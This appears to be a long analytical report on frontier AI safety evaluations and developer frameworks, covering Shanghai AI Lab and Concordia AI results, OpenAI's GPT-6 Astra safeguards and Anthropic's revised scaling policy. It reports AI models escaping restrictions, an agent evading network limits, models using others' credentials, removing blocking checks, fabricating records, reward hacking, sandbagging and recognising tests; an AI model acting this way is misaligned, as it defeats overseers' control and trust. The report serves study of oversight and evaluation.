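Models often didn't refuse enough harmful requests to offset this ability. Concordia AI tested models on two sets of harmful biology questions. On one, 40% of the models refused more than four-fifths of the questions, while 35% refused fewer than half. On the other, only 15% refused more than four-fifths, and 35% refused fewer than one in five. The difference suggests that one benchmark isn't enough to judge a model's safeguards. Refusal rates for dangerous chemistry questions also varied widely and had barely improved in a year.

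To test persuasion, Chen and colleagues measured whether a model could substantially shift the opinions of a person or another model through conversation. They were most concerned about hidden or unfair influence that harmed the person being persuaded, but the same ability has good uses, such as talking someone out of a false belief about vaccines. A yellow result for persuasion is therefore a reason to look at how people could use the model, and is weaker evidence of danger than a yellow result for weapons.

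Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication, and some reached it for deception. These findings and the hacking results suggest that developers should repeat their safety tests whenever they add extended reasoning to a model, even if they change nothing else.

### The February 2026 update

For version 1.5, Liu and colleagues tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and eight models from Chinese companies. They updated five areas: cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. They did not update biological and chemical risks, the area with the least certain result in 2025.

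The new tests were more complicated and focused more on AI agents. For cyber offence, Liu and colleagues added 17 scenarios to their test of autonomous attacks, bringing it to 32 practice environments. They reported, much as the previous year's summary had, that models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult capture-the-flag problems but failed at those that needed long planning. To test persuasion, they had models try to change each other's opinions and found that recent reasoning models were much better at it than earlier generations.

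Liu and colleagues also looked at how a model might become deceptive by accident if a developer fine-tunes it on data that contains some bad examples, such as wrong advice on one subject. They found that making just 1% to 5% of the examples bad was enough to make a model dishonest about other subjects too. In a set of 10,000 training examples, that would be 100 to 500 bad ones, few enough for a developer to overlook.

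For uncontrolled AI research, the evaluations covered "misevolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe habits as it adds to its own memory and tools, without anyone retraining the model. For example, a programming agent might learn that skipping a slow security check pleases its users, save that lesson and apply it to every later job.

They also watched OpenClaw, an AI agent, on Moltbook, a social network where agents post and reply to one another. These interactions didn't appear to make it less safe. For self-replication, they added a scenario in which a model faces repeated threats of shutdown.

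Liu and colleagues tried safeguards as well, with mixed results:

| Problem | Safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Extra training | Opinion-shift scores fell by up to 62.36%, with no loss of general capability |
| Deception caused by bad training data | A smaller share of bad examples | Small but measurable gains in honesty |
| Misevolution | Safety reminders and rules in the agent's instructions | Only superficial protection; unsafe tool use and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) continued |
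| Software flaws | Repeated contests between attacking and defending AI teams | Better success at repairing flaws |

The persuasion result is the most impressive, but "up to" means it is the best case. The training seems to make a model harder to persuade, since Liu and colleagues describe it as a remedy for "persuasion vulnerabilities". That could stop one agent from talking another into something harmful, but it would do much less to protect a person talking to a manipulative model.

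The failure of written instructions matters more for everyday use, because instructions are the easiest safeguard to add and often the first one a company tries. If an agent can gradually stop following them as it gains experience, the company also needs controls outside the agent, such as limits on which tools it can use.

The two Shanghai studies don't form a consistent series. Their main lists of models don't overlap, and many of the tests changed. The headline findings of version 1.5 concern particular failures and defences, and don't include an overall result by zone like the one from 2025. Concordia AI's platform is a better source on whether models are getting safer, because it is meant to track changes over time.

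### How Concordia AI measures risk

The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It rates models with three measures:

- the **Capability Score**, which reflects tests of dangerous or potentially dangerous abilities, such as exploiting software flaws;
- the **Safety Score**, which reflects how well a model resists misuse or behaves honestly;
- the **Risk Index**, which tracks the overall danger and is of most concern when high capability comes with weak safety.

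Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on it if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, model B scores 70 and 40, and model C scores 65 and 50. C isn't on the frontier, because B is more capable and less safe. A and B are both on it, because A is more capable than B but also safer. The frontier shows which models most need attention without anyone having to decide how many points of safety make up for a point of capability.

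In the year up to the first report, the highest Risk Index of any model so far rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This measure can't fall, and it would rise if one company released an unusually dangerous model, even if every other company improved.

The results for individual companies were more varied. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Risk rose sharply for Grok in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biology. The least risky families included some of the most capable models, so a highly capable model doesn't necessarily have a high Risk Index.

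In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July. In August, it reported in the newsletter that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold".

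The severalfold rise is far larger than any increase in the first report. But it coincided with a new version of the platform, and new tests or a new way of calculating the index can raise scores even if the models haven't changed. The comparison is fair only if Concordia scored the older models by the same method. The threshold is also Concordia's own, so crossing it isn't the same as crossing a yellow or red line in the Shanghai framework.

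### Whether safety has kept pace

Most of the evidence suggests that safety is not keeping pace with capability, if keeping pace means improving at the same rate. Concordia AI found in 2025 that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. The move to reasoning models would be an almost horizontal line on a graph of the AI-45° Law. Loss-of-control safety also stagnated in early 2026 while capability kept rising.

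Misuse is a partial exception, because safeguards against it improved in early 2026. They had much room to improve. In the first report, Concordia tested models against 31 jailbreaking methods, and only 40% of them scored above 80 out of 100, while 20% scored below 60. Only the GPT and Claude families stayed above 80 throughout.

It makes sense that safety against misuse would improve first. A developer can collect harmful requests, train a model to refuse them and measure the result within days. To reduce the risk of loss of control, the developer has to find out how a model would act without signs that it is being monitored, and there are few real cases to train on. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to fix a jailbreak that embarrasses them in public than to fix a tendency that may never show up in normal use.

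If keeping pace means having enough protection, whether safeguards are doing so depends on the developer. A company whose models refuse nearly all dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks may have adequate safeguards even if the industry average is poor. For misuse, the average also matters less than the weakest capable model, because criminals can choose which model to use. Liu and colleagues note that in late 2025, open models accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Attackers can strip the safeguards from open models, so a rising average refusal rate would overstate how well protected the public is.

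### How the cyber result has aged

The 2025 finding that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence appears to have become outdated quickly. By Concordia AI's first report, the best score on CyBench was 40%, compared with 25% in the Shanghai tests, and the top score on a separate test of exploiting software flaws had risen over the year from 55.4 to 91.7. Different models and test conditions may explain part of the higher CyBench score.

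AISI found that in 2023 the best models could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year of experience, and that in 2025 models began to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. This doesn't directly contradict the Shanghai result for 2025. AISI reported the best performance by any model so far, which may have come from a model outside the Shanghai sample, and completing some expert tasks isn't the same as carrying out a whole attack reliably. Still, the green zone in the Shanghai table gives a much more reassuring impression than AISI's results.

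By 2026, evidence had also come from outside practice environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and OpenAI had classed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Hu Naying, a safety official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, described similar behaviour in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), a commentary on AI systems that overstep their limits. When the academy tried to reproduce the behaviour, some frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems under certain test conditions.

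Hu also warned against reading too much into such incidents. Some evaluators switch off the public product's safeguards, so the results show what a model can do, not how risky it is in everyday use. The incidents also don't prove that AI is widely out of control, but they do show that a developer can't treat a mid-2025 result as evidence about late-2026 models.

### Tests that bring out too little

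Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability. Chen and colleagues allowed each model 75 messages and five attempts on a test of general assistant skills, but only 30 messages and one attempt on the hacking problems. They therefore tried harder to elicit helpful abilities than dangerous ones, although real attackers can try as often as they like.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of runs can matter. If a model solves a problem in one run out of five, a single run will miss that ability 80% of the time. With five independent runs, the evaluators would miss it only about 33% of the time:

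0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The message limit may also have hidden some ability. Many of the failures occurred when models, including strong ones such as o4-mini, ran out of rounds. Some of these attempts would probably have failed anyway, but others might have succeeded with more rounds.

Scores could instead have been too high, because the problems came from past competitions and the models had unrestricted internet access, so a model might have found a published solution. Hu describes models that got the answers to an evaluation from outside sources instead of solving the problems. An evaluator has to read the record of the model's actions to tell this apart from skill. Getting answers this way is still a warning sign about the model's behaviour, even when it provides little evidence about the model's ability to hack.

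### Models that recognise tests

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

This undermines tests of deception and loss of control the most, because a model may behave well only when it knows someone is watching. Chen and colleagues' check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, has a similar weakness, since a model that hides its ability well enough might also hide that it is doing so.

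Mistaking a real system for part of a test can also be dangerous. Hu describes models that worked out that a target was probably real, then explained this away as part of the test and carried on. Making tests more realistic so that models don't recognise them may therefore also make it easier for a model to confuse tests with real systems. Hu argues that telling a model not to go online won't solve this, because instructions can't replace an actual barrier between the test network and the internet.

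Evaluators can learn more from an agent's actions during a task than from its final answer. Hu points out that unusual actions can be buried among many normal ones. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after every material change, but an agent that changes as it gains experience, as in the misevolution tests, would also need retesting when the developer had changed nothing.

### Benchmarks and real harm

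Evaluators use a benchmark in place of something they can't safely or easily measure. Hacking problems usually test one skill at a time, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, while real attackers often have to combine several. A high score shows that a model has some of the necessary skills. A low score is more reassuring if attackers also lack the skill the model is missing.

The link between test results and harm is weakest for loss of control. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or what it has done. Only four models scored above 80 on its honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. These are poor results for products people rely on, but a model can lie under pressure without being able to escape human control. A risk index that includes this kind of test can rise when models become less honest, even if they are no better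 at escaping control.

### Who runs the tests

Developers know their models best and can test them with safeguards switched off, but they also have a commercial interest in results that let them release the model. More companies now commission outside evaluations, but the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that these were "far from independent". They also thought that companies' evaluations covered too few risks and had weak validity, meaning the tests might not measure what they were supposed to.

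Neither of Shanghai AI Laboratory's main lists includes a model the lab trained, so it avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. AI45Lab has also released DeepSafe, a set of evaluation tools with more than 25 datasets, which makes it easier for others to repeat and criticise its work.

But outside testers often have less access. Chen and colleagues had to use the proprietary models through the companies' services, where a filter or refusal could stop a model from showing what it can do. That may be a fair test of the product for a customer without special access, but it could greatly underestimate the danger from a thief who has stolen the weights. To test for both, an outside evaluator would need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide.

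## How safeguards are matched to a threshold and judged sufficient

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to choose safeguards and then decide whether they reduce the risk enough. The frameworks give more guidance on which safeguards to use than on how well they must work. OpenAI had to make both decisions in late summer 2026, when GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

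### Kinds of safeguard

Most developers use some combination of these five:

| Safeguard | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and respect limits | A jailbreak gets round the refusal, or the model behaves differently in an unfamiliar situation |
| Misuse filters | Block dangerous requests and answers with separate software | An attacker splits a request into harmless-looking parts |
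| Access limits | Reserve risky functions for vetted users, or restrict the tools a model can use | Someone steals or misuses a vetted account |
| Monitoring | Alerts staff or stops the model when it does something dangerous | The alert comes too late, or never |
| Security of weights | Stops thieves from copying the model | A thief runs the copy without filters, access limits or monitoring |

Weight security matters more than its place in the table suggests, because three of the other safeguards work only while the developer controls the model.

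Developers combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, an approach known as defence in depth, which works only if the safeguards have different weaknesses. OpenAI's account of 18 November 2026 describes four layers: the model's own alignment, isolation and security, software that blocks dangerous activity, and monitoring. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), if one layer fails, the others should each prevent the harm, reduce it or raise an alarm.

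### Security levels

Several frameworks refer to a five-level scale for the security of model weights from RAND, an American research organisation. Each level is defined by the attackers a developer should be able to keep out. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 3 covers criminal groups and disloyal employees, and level 5 covers the most determined operations by the most capable states.

The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 versions of the main frameworks and found that Google DeepMind aligned its security with RAND levels 2, 3 and 4. Google DeepMind didn't list the measures for each level because it expected them to change a lot. Anthropic took a similar approach with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, which specified which attackers it did and didn't cover.

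Naming the attacker that safeguards must stop gives engineers a clear goal and lets them replace outdated defences without rewriting the policy. But it is hard to verify that a company has reached the goal. A company that has never noticed a theft may be secure or may have missed one. Hired testers can try to steal the weights, but they can't bribe employees or spend years on the attempt, as a state might.

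The scale also deals mainly with people trying to break in, but the Hugging Face breach came from models that had escaped. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Security could then improve along with capability, which is close to the goal of the AI-45° Law. But a defending model may have the same flaws as the model it guards against.

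### From a zone or threshold to a set of safeguards

The Shanghai framework scales safeguards by zone, from ordinary monitoring in the green zone to suspension in the red. The zones determine whether safeguards should be strengthened but not by how much, so assessors decide whether the new safeguards are sufficient when they repeat the evaluation with them in place.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy set requirements for each level. For deployment, ASL-3 required the company to work out likely attacks, use several layers of defence, test them with simulated attacks, fix weaknesses quickly, monitor use and vet trusted users. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under this standard. The Future of Life Institute noted that the requirements were high-level outcomes, with no measurable procedure for meeting them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so its current requirements may differ.

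OpenAI's thresholds mainly determine when safeguards are required. The Preparedness Framework gives only examples of suitable safeguards, so OpenAI chooses them for each model. For GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High for biological and chemical risks, it used refusal training, real-time filters and action against suspicious accounts.

Google DeepMind can act before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyber risk but not the level itself, so the company tested more often and sped up work on safeguards. Meta chooses safeguards to suit the model and the release plan, from options such as misuse filters, blocking access from certain places and staged release.

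A fixed set of safeguards is easier for outsiders to check, while a flexible set can fit the model better. The Future of Life Institute found that the safeguards in xAI's 2025 framework didn't correspond to its thresholds, so the framework had neither advantage and didn't make clear what would follow if a model crossed a threshold.

### Lists, attacks and judgement

The easiest way to judge whether safeguards are sufficient is to check them against a list of measures. An auditor can confirm that a company has filters, an incident team and encrypted weights, but the list may not show whether each measure is applied where it is needed. OpenAI had a monitoring system before July 2026, but Constantin reports that it wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

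Red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, is better at revealing such gaps. OpenAI now has AI "auditor agents" do some of this work. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, these agents alter a task, watch the model's response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

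A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is only limited evidence that none exists. Human testers run out of time and ideas. Automated testers can make far more attempts, but they may miss weaknesses they share with the model being tested.

Even a thorough test may not predict behaviour in real use. Perhaps surprisingly, OpenAI found that models which often reason about what they are expected to do in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for ranking models. They were less useful for estimating how often a model would misbehave, and judging whether safeguards are sufficient requires that estimate.

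The third standard is residual risk. OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report that sets out how severe harm could occur, what they have done about each possibility, how well it works and how much risk is left. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

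This approach uses much more evidence than a list or a single test, but its weakness is the standard. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the people who decide what is sufficient work for a company that wants to release the model.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants have long written them. The developer must set out every claim the conclusion depends on, so a critic can challenge a particular claim instead of a general impression of safety.

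OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, an outside assessor that studies deception by AI models, shows what such claims look like. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, a behaviour it calls subversion. It will test four claims:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out;
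- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim could be wrong. Training might produce a tendency nobody meant to reward, and testers might fail to create the situation that triggers it. The claims also aren't independent. If OpenAI can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record during internal use is much weaker evidence, because models may have made unnoticed attempts. A reviewer should therefore spend the most effort on detection.

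OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Aircraft engineers can reuse much of the evidence from a previous design, but OpenAI warns that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

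Even a careful safety case can leave out a danger its writers did not think of. MIRI makes the same objection to risk modelling. Outside reviewers can help if they have enough access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs.

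Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals limit its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot's access appeared much more restricted than the "employee level" access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. thezvi approved of the four assessors but thought the terms fell short of that promise. The arrangement is still a clear improvement on testing a finished product from outside.

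OpenAI proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry in an essay of 30 November, described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easier to compare than the ability to help with a weapon, but it measures general ability and has some of the same drawbacks as model size. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

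### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It began to apply stricter safeguards before it had a firm finding, as it had in June 2025 when its models approached the High threshold for biology. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights and more monitoring among the changes. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's cyber abilities before release.

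OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes two of the results behind the decision. In one test, Astra combined new flaws in a web browser to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the host computer. In another, it combined flaws in a hardened operating system to gain privileges it wasn't supposed to have.

OpenAI then restricted the model's most dangerous abilities separately from the model itself. The standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, even writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. At first, only a limited group of testers could use the model for those tasks. Exame's *OpenAI limita modelo 'poderoso' após IA atingir nível crítico de risco cibernético* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. Accounts that appear high-risk face stricter limits.

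These restrictions also affect well-intentioned people. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, told reporters that the measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. For example, a security engineer outside the vetted group can't use Astra to confirm that a flaw in her own product is exploitable.

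As part of its case that the safeguards were adequate, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

That is a big gain, but it doesn't settle whether 91.5% is enough. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once:

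1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI may notice a suspicious account and block it before the tenth attempt. Filters and monitoring may also stop requests that the model fails to refuse. But attackers can learn from their failures and open new accounts. To judge the figure, a reader would need to know how often attackers get past all the layers and how often they can succeed before the risk becomes too high.

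OpenAI also later tested its safeguards against the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra had no part. It believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the breach if applied to the research model involved. This is more reassuring about the safeguards' design than about OpenAI's ability to apply them everywhere they are needed. A test against a known attack also can't show how well the safeguards would work against a new one.

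There was also contrary evidence. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's own system card (the safety report it publishes with a model) recorded a measurable decline in how well people could monitor Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The card also reported gains in alignment and resistance to jailbreaks. A model that misbehaves less often but is harder to monitor may be safer overall, but if it isn't, its developer is less likely to find out.

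OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The published evidence strongly supports the claim that Astra is better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol. It supports OpenAI's conclusion less strongly, because Astra is also more dangerous and the Preparedness Framework doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

### Reviews from research to release

The account of 18 November explains how OpenAI adjusts safeguards as a model moves towards the public. 日本時事新聞 summarises the three stages and notes that the reviews between them cover the safeguards as well as the model:

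| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and outside organisations | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it cuts training off from the internet and monitors everything its frontier models do. It also has its strongest models look for ways out of the training environment. Once employees start using a model, the model can reach the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and before allowing it, tests whether the model evades restrictions and whether monitors can follow its actions.

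Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, and for its most capable models it brings in outside testers. It also reviews the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. After release, investigators look for patterns across several accounts, which a filter that checks one request at a time would miss.

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring needed extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitored, or about 20 more chips for every 100 running a monitored model. (Inference is the running of a model, as opposed to updating its weights.) The figure covers only the monitored work and varies a lot from task to task, so Constantin's description of it as "a fifth of the machine" is a little too simple. The extra computing power is still enough to give a company that monitors less an advantage over its rivals.

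Safeguards also depend on how quickly people respond after detection. On 20 September, an agent in training got round its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. Its August policy had called for a pause if staff couldn't dismiss a serious alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but most of the delay in September came before anyone gave that order.

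### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards stop working when a developer publishes a model's weights, since nobody can monitor or recall the copies and users can remove the model's refusals. Weaknesses are also harder to fix, because owners of downloaded copies can ignore an update that the developer of a hosted model could apply for every user at once.

OpenAI can offer Astra to the public and limit its exploit-writing to vetted testers because it runs the model on its own machines. A developer who publishes one set of weights gives everyone the same abilities. That developer could publish a weaker model and keep the stronger one as a hosted service, or leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model has fewer dangerous abilities for users to unlock. Filtering the data this way suits some areas of biology better than cybersecurity, because the skills needed to attack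 software overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

The developer of an open-weight model has to prove more before release than the developer of a closed one. Showing that the model refuses 91.5% of dangerous requests would be weak evidence of safety, because the people of most concern would remove the refusals. The developer needs to show that the model would pose an acceptable risk without refusals, or that society's defences could cope with the risk.

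This matters most for Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models. When the Future of Life Institute compared 2025 safety frameworks, it found none published by DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai has since worked with Concordia AI on the 2026 open-weight framework, and in September 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.3.

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model step by step, for example by giving it to selected partners or running it as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The developer can then see how people try to misuse the model while there is still time to change or withdraw it, and defenders get time to fix flaws the model can find. But a hosted trial won't reveal what people could do by altering the weights. The delay is useful only if the developer tests for that separately and is prepared to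 keep the weights private if the results are bad.

In October, Concordia AI reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was curbing the use of its Kimi models for cyber offence. The protection such curbs give depends on where the developer puts them. Filters and trained refusals can restrain users of Kimi's hosted service, but to limit what a determined attacker could do with the weights, Moonshot would have to make the model itself less capable of cyberattacks.

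## What the frameworks require when safety falls behind

When a developer can't make a model's safeguards good enough, it can stop training the model, stop employees from using it, or hold back its release. Most of the frameworks commit the developer to at least one of these steps, in line with the Seoul commitments. They differ in which steps they require and in how easily the developer could decide that it doesn't have to take them.

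### The stopping clauses

The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta follow their 2025 texts, which both companies have since revised.

| Framework | Who decides | What stops | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai framework, red zone | The developer's own risk committees and review boards | Development, deployment or both | Safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Release, and training of equally or more capable models | The required safeguards are in place |
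| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Company leaders, with a role for the board | Development, if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and the risk is significant | A strong argument that the risk is low enough, or the loss of the lead |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Company leaders, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Release at the High threshold, and further development at Critical | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
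| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Release, and possibly further development | Adequate mitigations |
| Meta | A leadership team | Release at High, and development at Critical | Mitigations that bring the risk below the threshold |

Each company decides whether it has to stop and when it may start again. OpenAI's clause is the strictest on training, since it requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. Google DeepMind said only that its response "may" include a hold. The Shanghai framework lets assessors choose between stopping development and stopping deployment, but it is guidance for the whole industry, so no company has to follow it.

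Internal use gets less attention than training or release. A company that only holds back a release can still use the model to write software and run experiments. Meta's first framework allowed only a core research team to access a model rated High risk, and Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that might greatly speed up AI research. These provisions matter more now that companies keep their strongest models internal for months.

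Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had the most detailed procedure for stopping deployment or training. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also monitor the abilities of any new model during training, and pause training if they reached the level of a model that already needed better security. Anthropic expected to need these restrictions rarely.

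### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that procedure with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), under which it promises to delay development only when it has a significant lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

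Anthropic also separated what it will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are stricter and which it doesn't promise to follow by itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep the world safe, a company that does less is falling short by its own account. He cites the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who would take Anthropic's failure to meet its own proposed rules, at least while it is ahead, as a sign that voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

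Two kinds of document replaced parts of the old policy. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the danger from all of Anthropic's models together, including risks that add little to what rivals' models already make possible. Outside experts review some of these reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers.

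The Roadmap's goals aren't binding, but Anthropic has met some of them. In February it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. This is a real achievement, but a company would want to meet such a goal anyway, so it is only weak evidence of whether Anthropic would carry out a plan that meant losing its lead.

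thezvi notes that the rewrite also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, cyber operations, and the checks at fixed increases in computing power. He considers the loss of a gate before release the most serious omission. The old safety levels required particular protections, whereas Anthropic now has to make a strong argument that the risk is low enough and judges for itself whether the argument is strong.

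Anthropic had a practical reason to give up on a simple trigger. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. A company that can't tell whether a condition holds will have trouble keeping a promise that depends on it. That difficulty could also have justified stopping sooner, but Anthropic chose the more permissive answer. It had made a similar but much smaller change in October 2024. After completing a round of evaluations three days late, it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse.

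In April, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks it should, a freedom it already had and that every company has.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's case for the change is that a company that stops alone may leave the world less safe. The argument has three premises:

1. If one careful developer pauses while others go on without strong safeguards, total risk doesn't fall.
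2. The others take the lead, and the companies with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The world is safer with a safety-minded company at or near the front, where it can study the strongest models and influence everyone else.

The first premise is much more convincing for misuse than for accidents. A criminal who can't use Claude will use another model, so withholding one company's product doesn't make its rivals' customers safer. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, with no criminal involved and no public release. A pause removes that kind of danger at the company that pauses, whatever its rivals do.

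Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of a model with disastrous results (the figures are invented). The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 9.6%. If one developer stops, it falls to 7.8%, unless the other four take more risk. Each of their risks would have to rise to about 2.5% to cancel the benefit of the pause. That might happen if they rushed to win the paused company's customers, but it might not. Anthropic would need evidence about how rivals respond to a pause, but the premise assumes their response.

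The second premise depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A pause of a few weeks could make a company lose its place among American developers but would be unlikely to give China the lead, whereas a year-long pause could do both.

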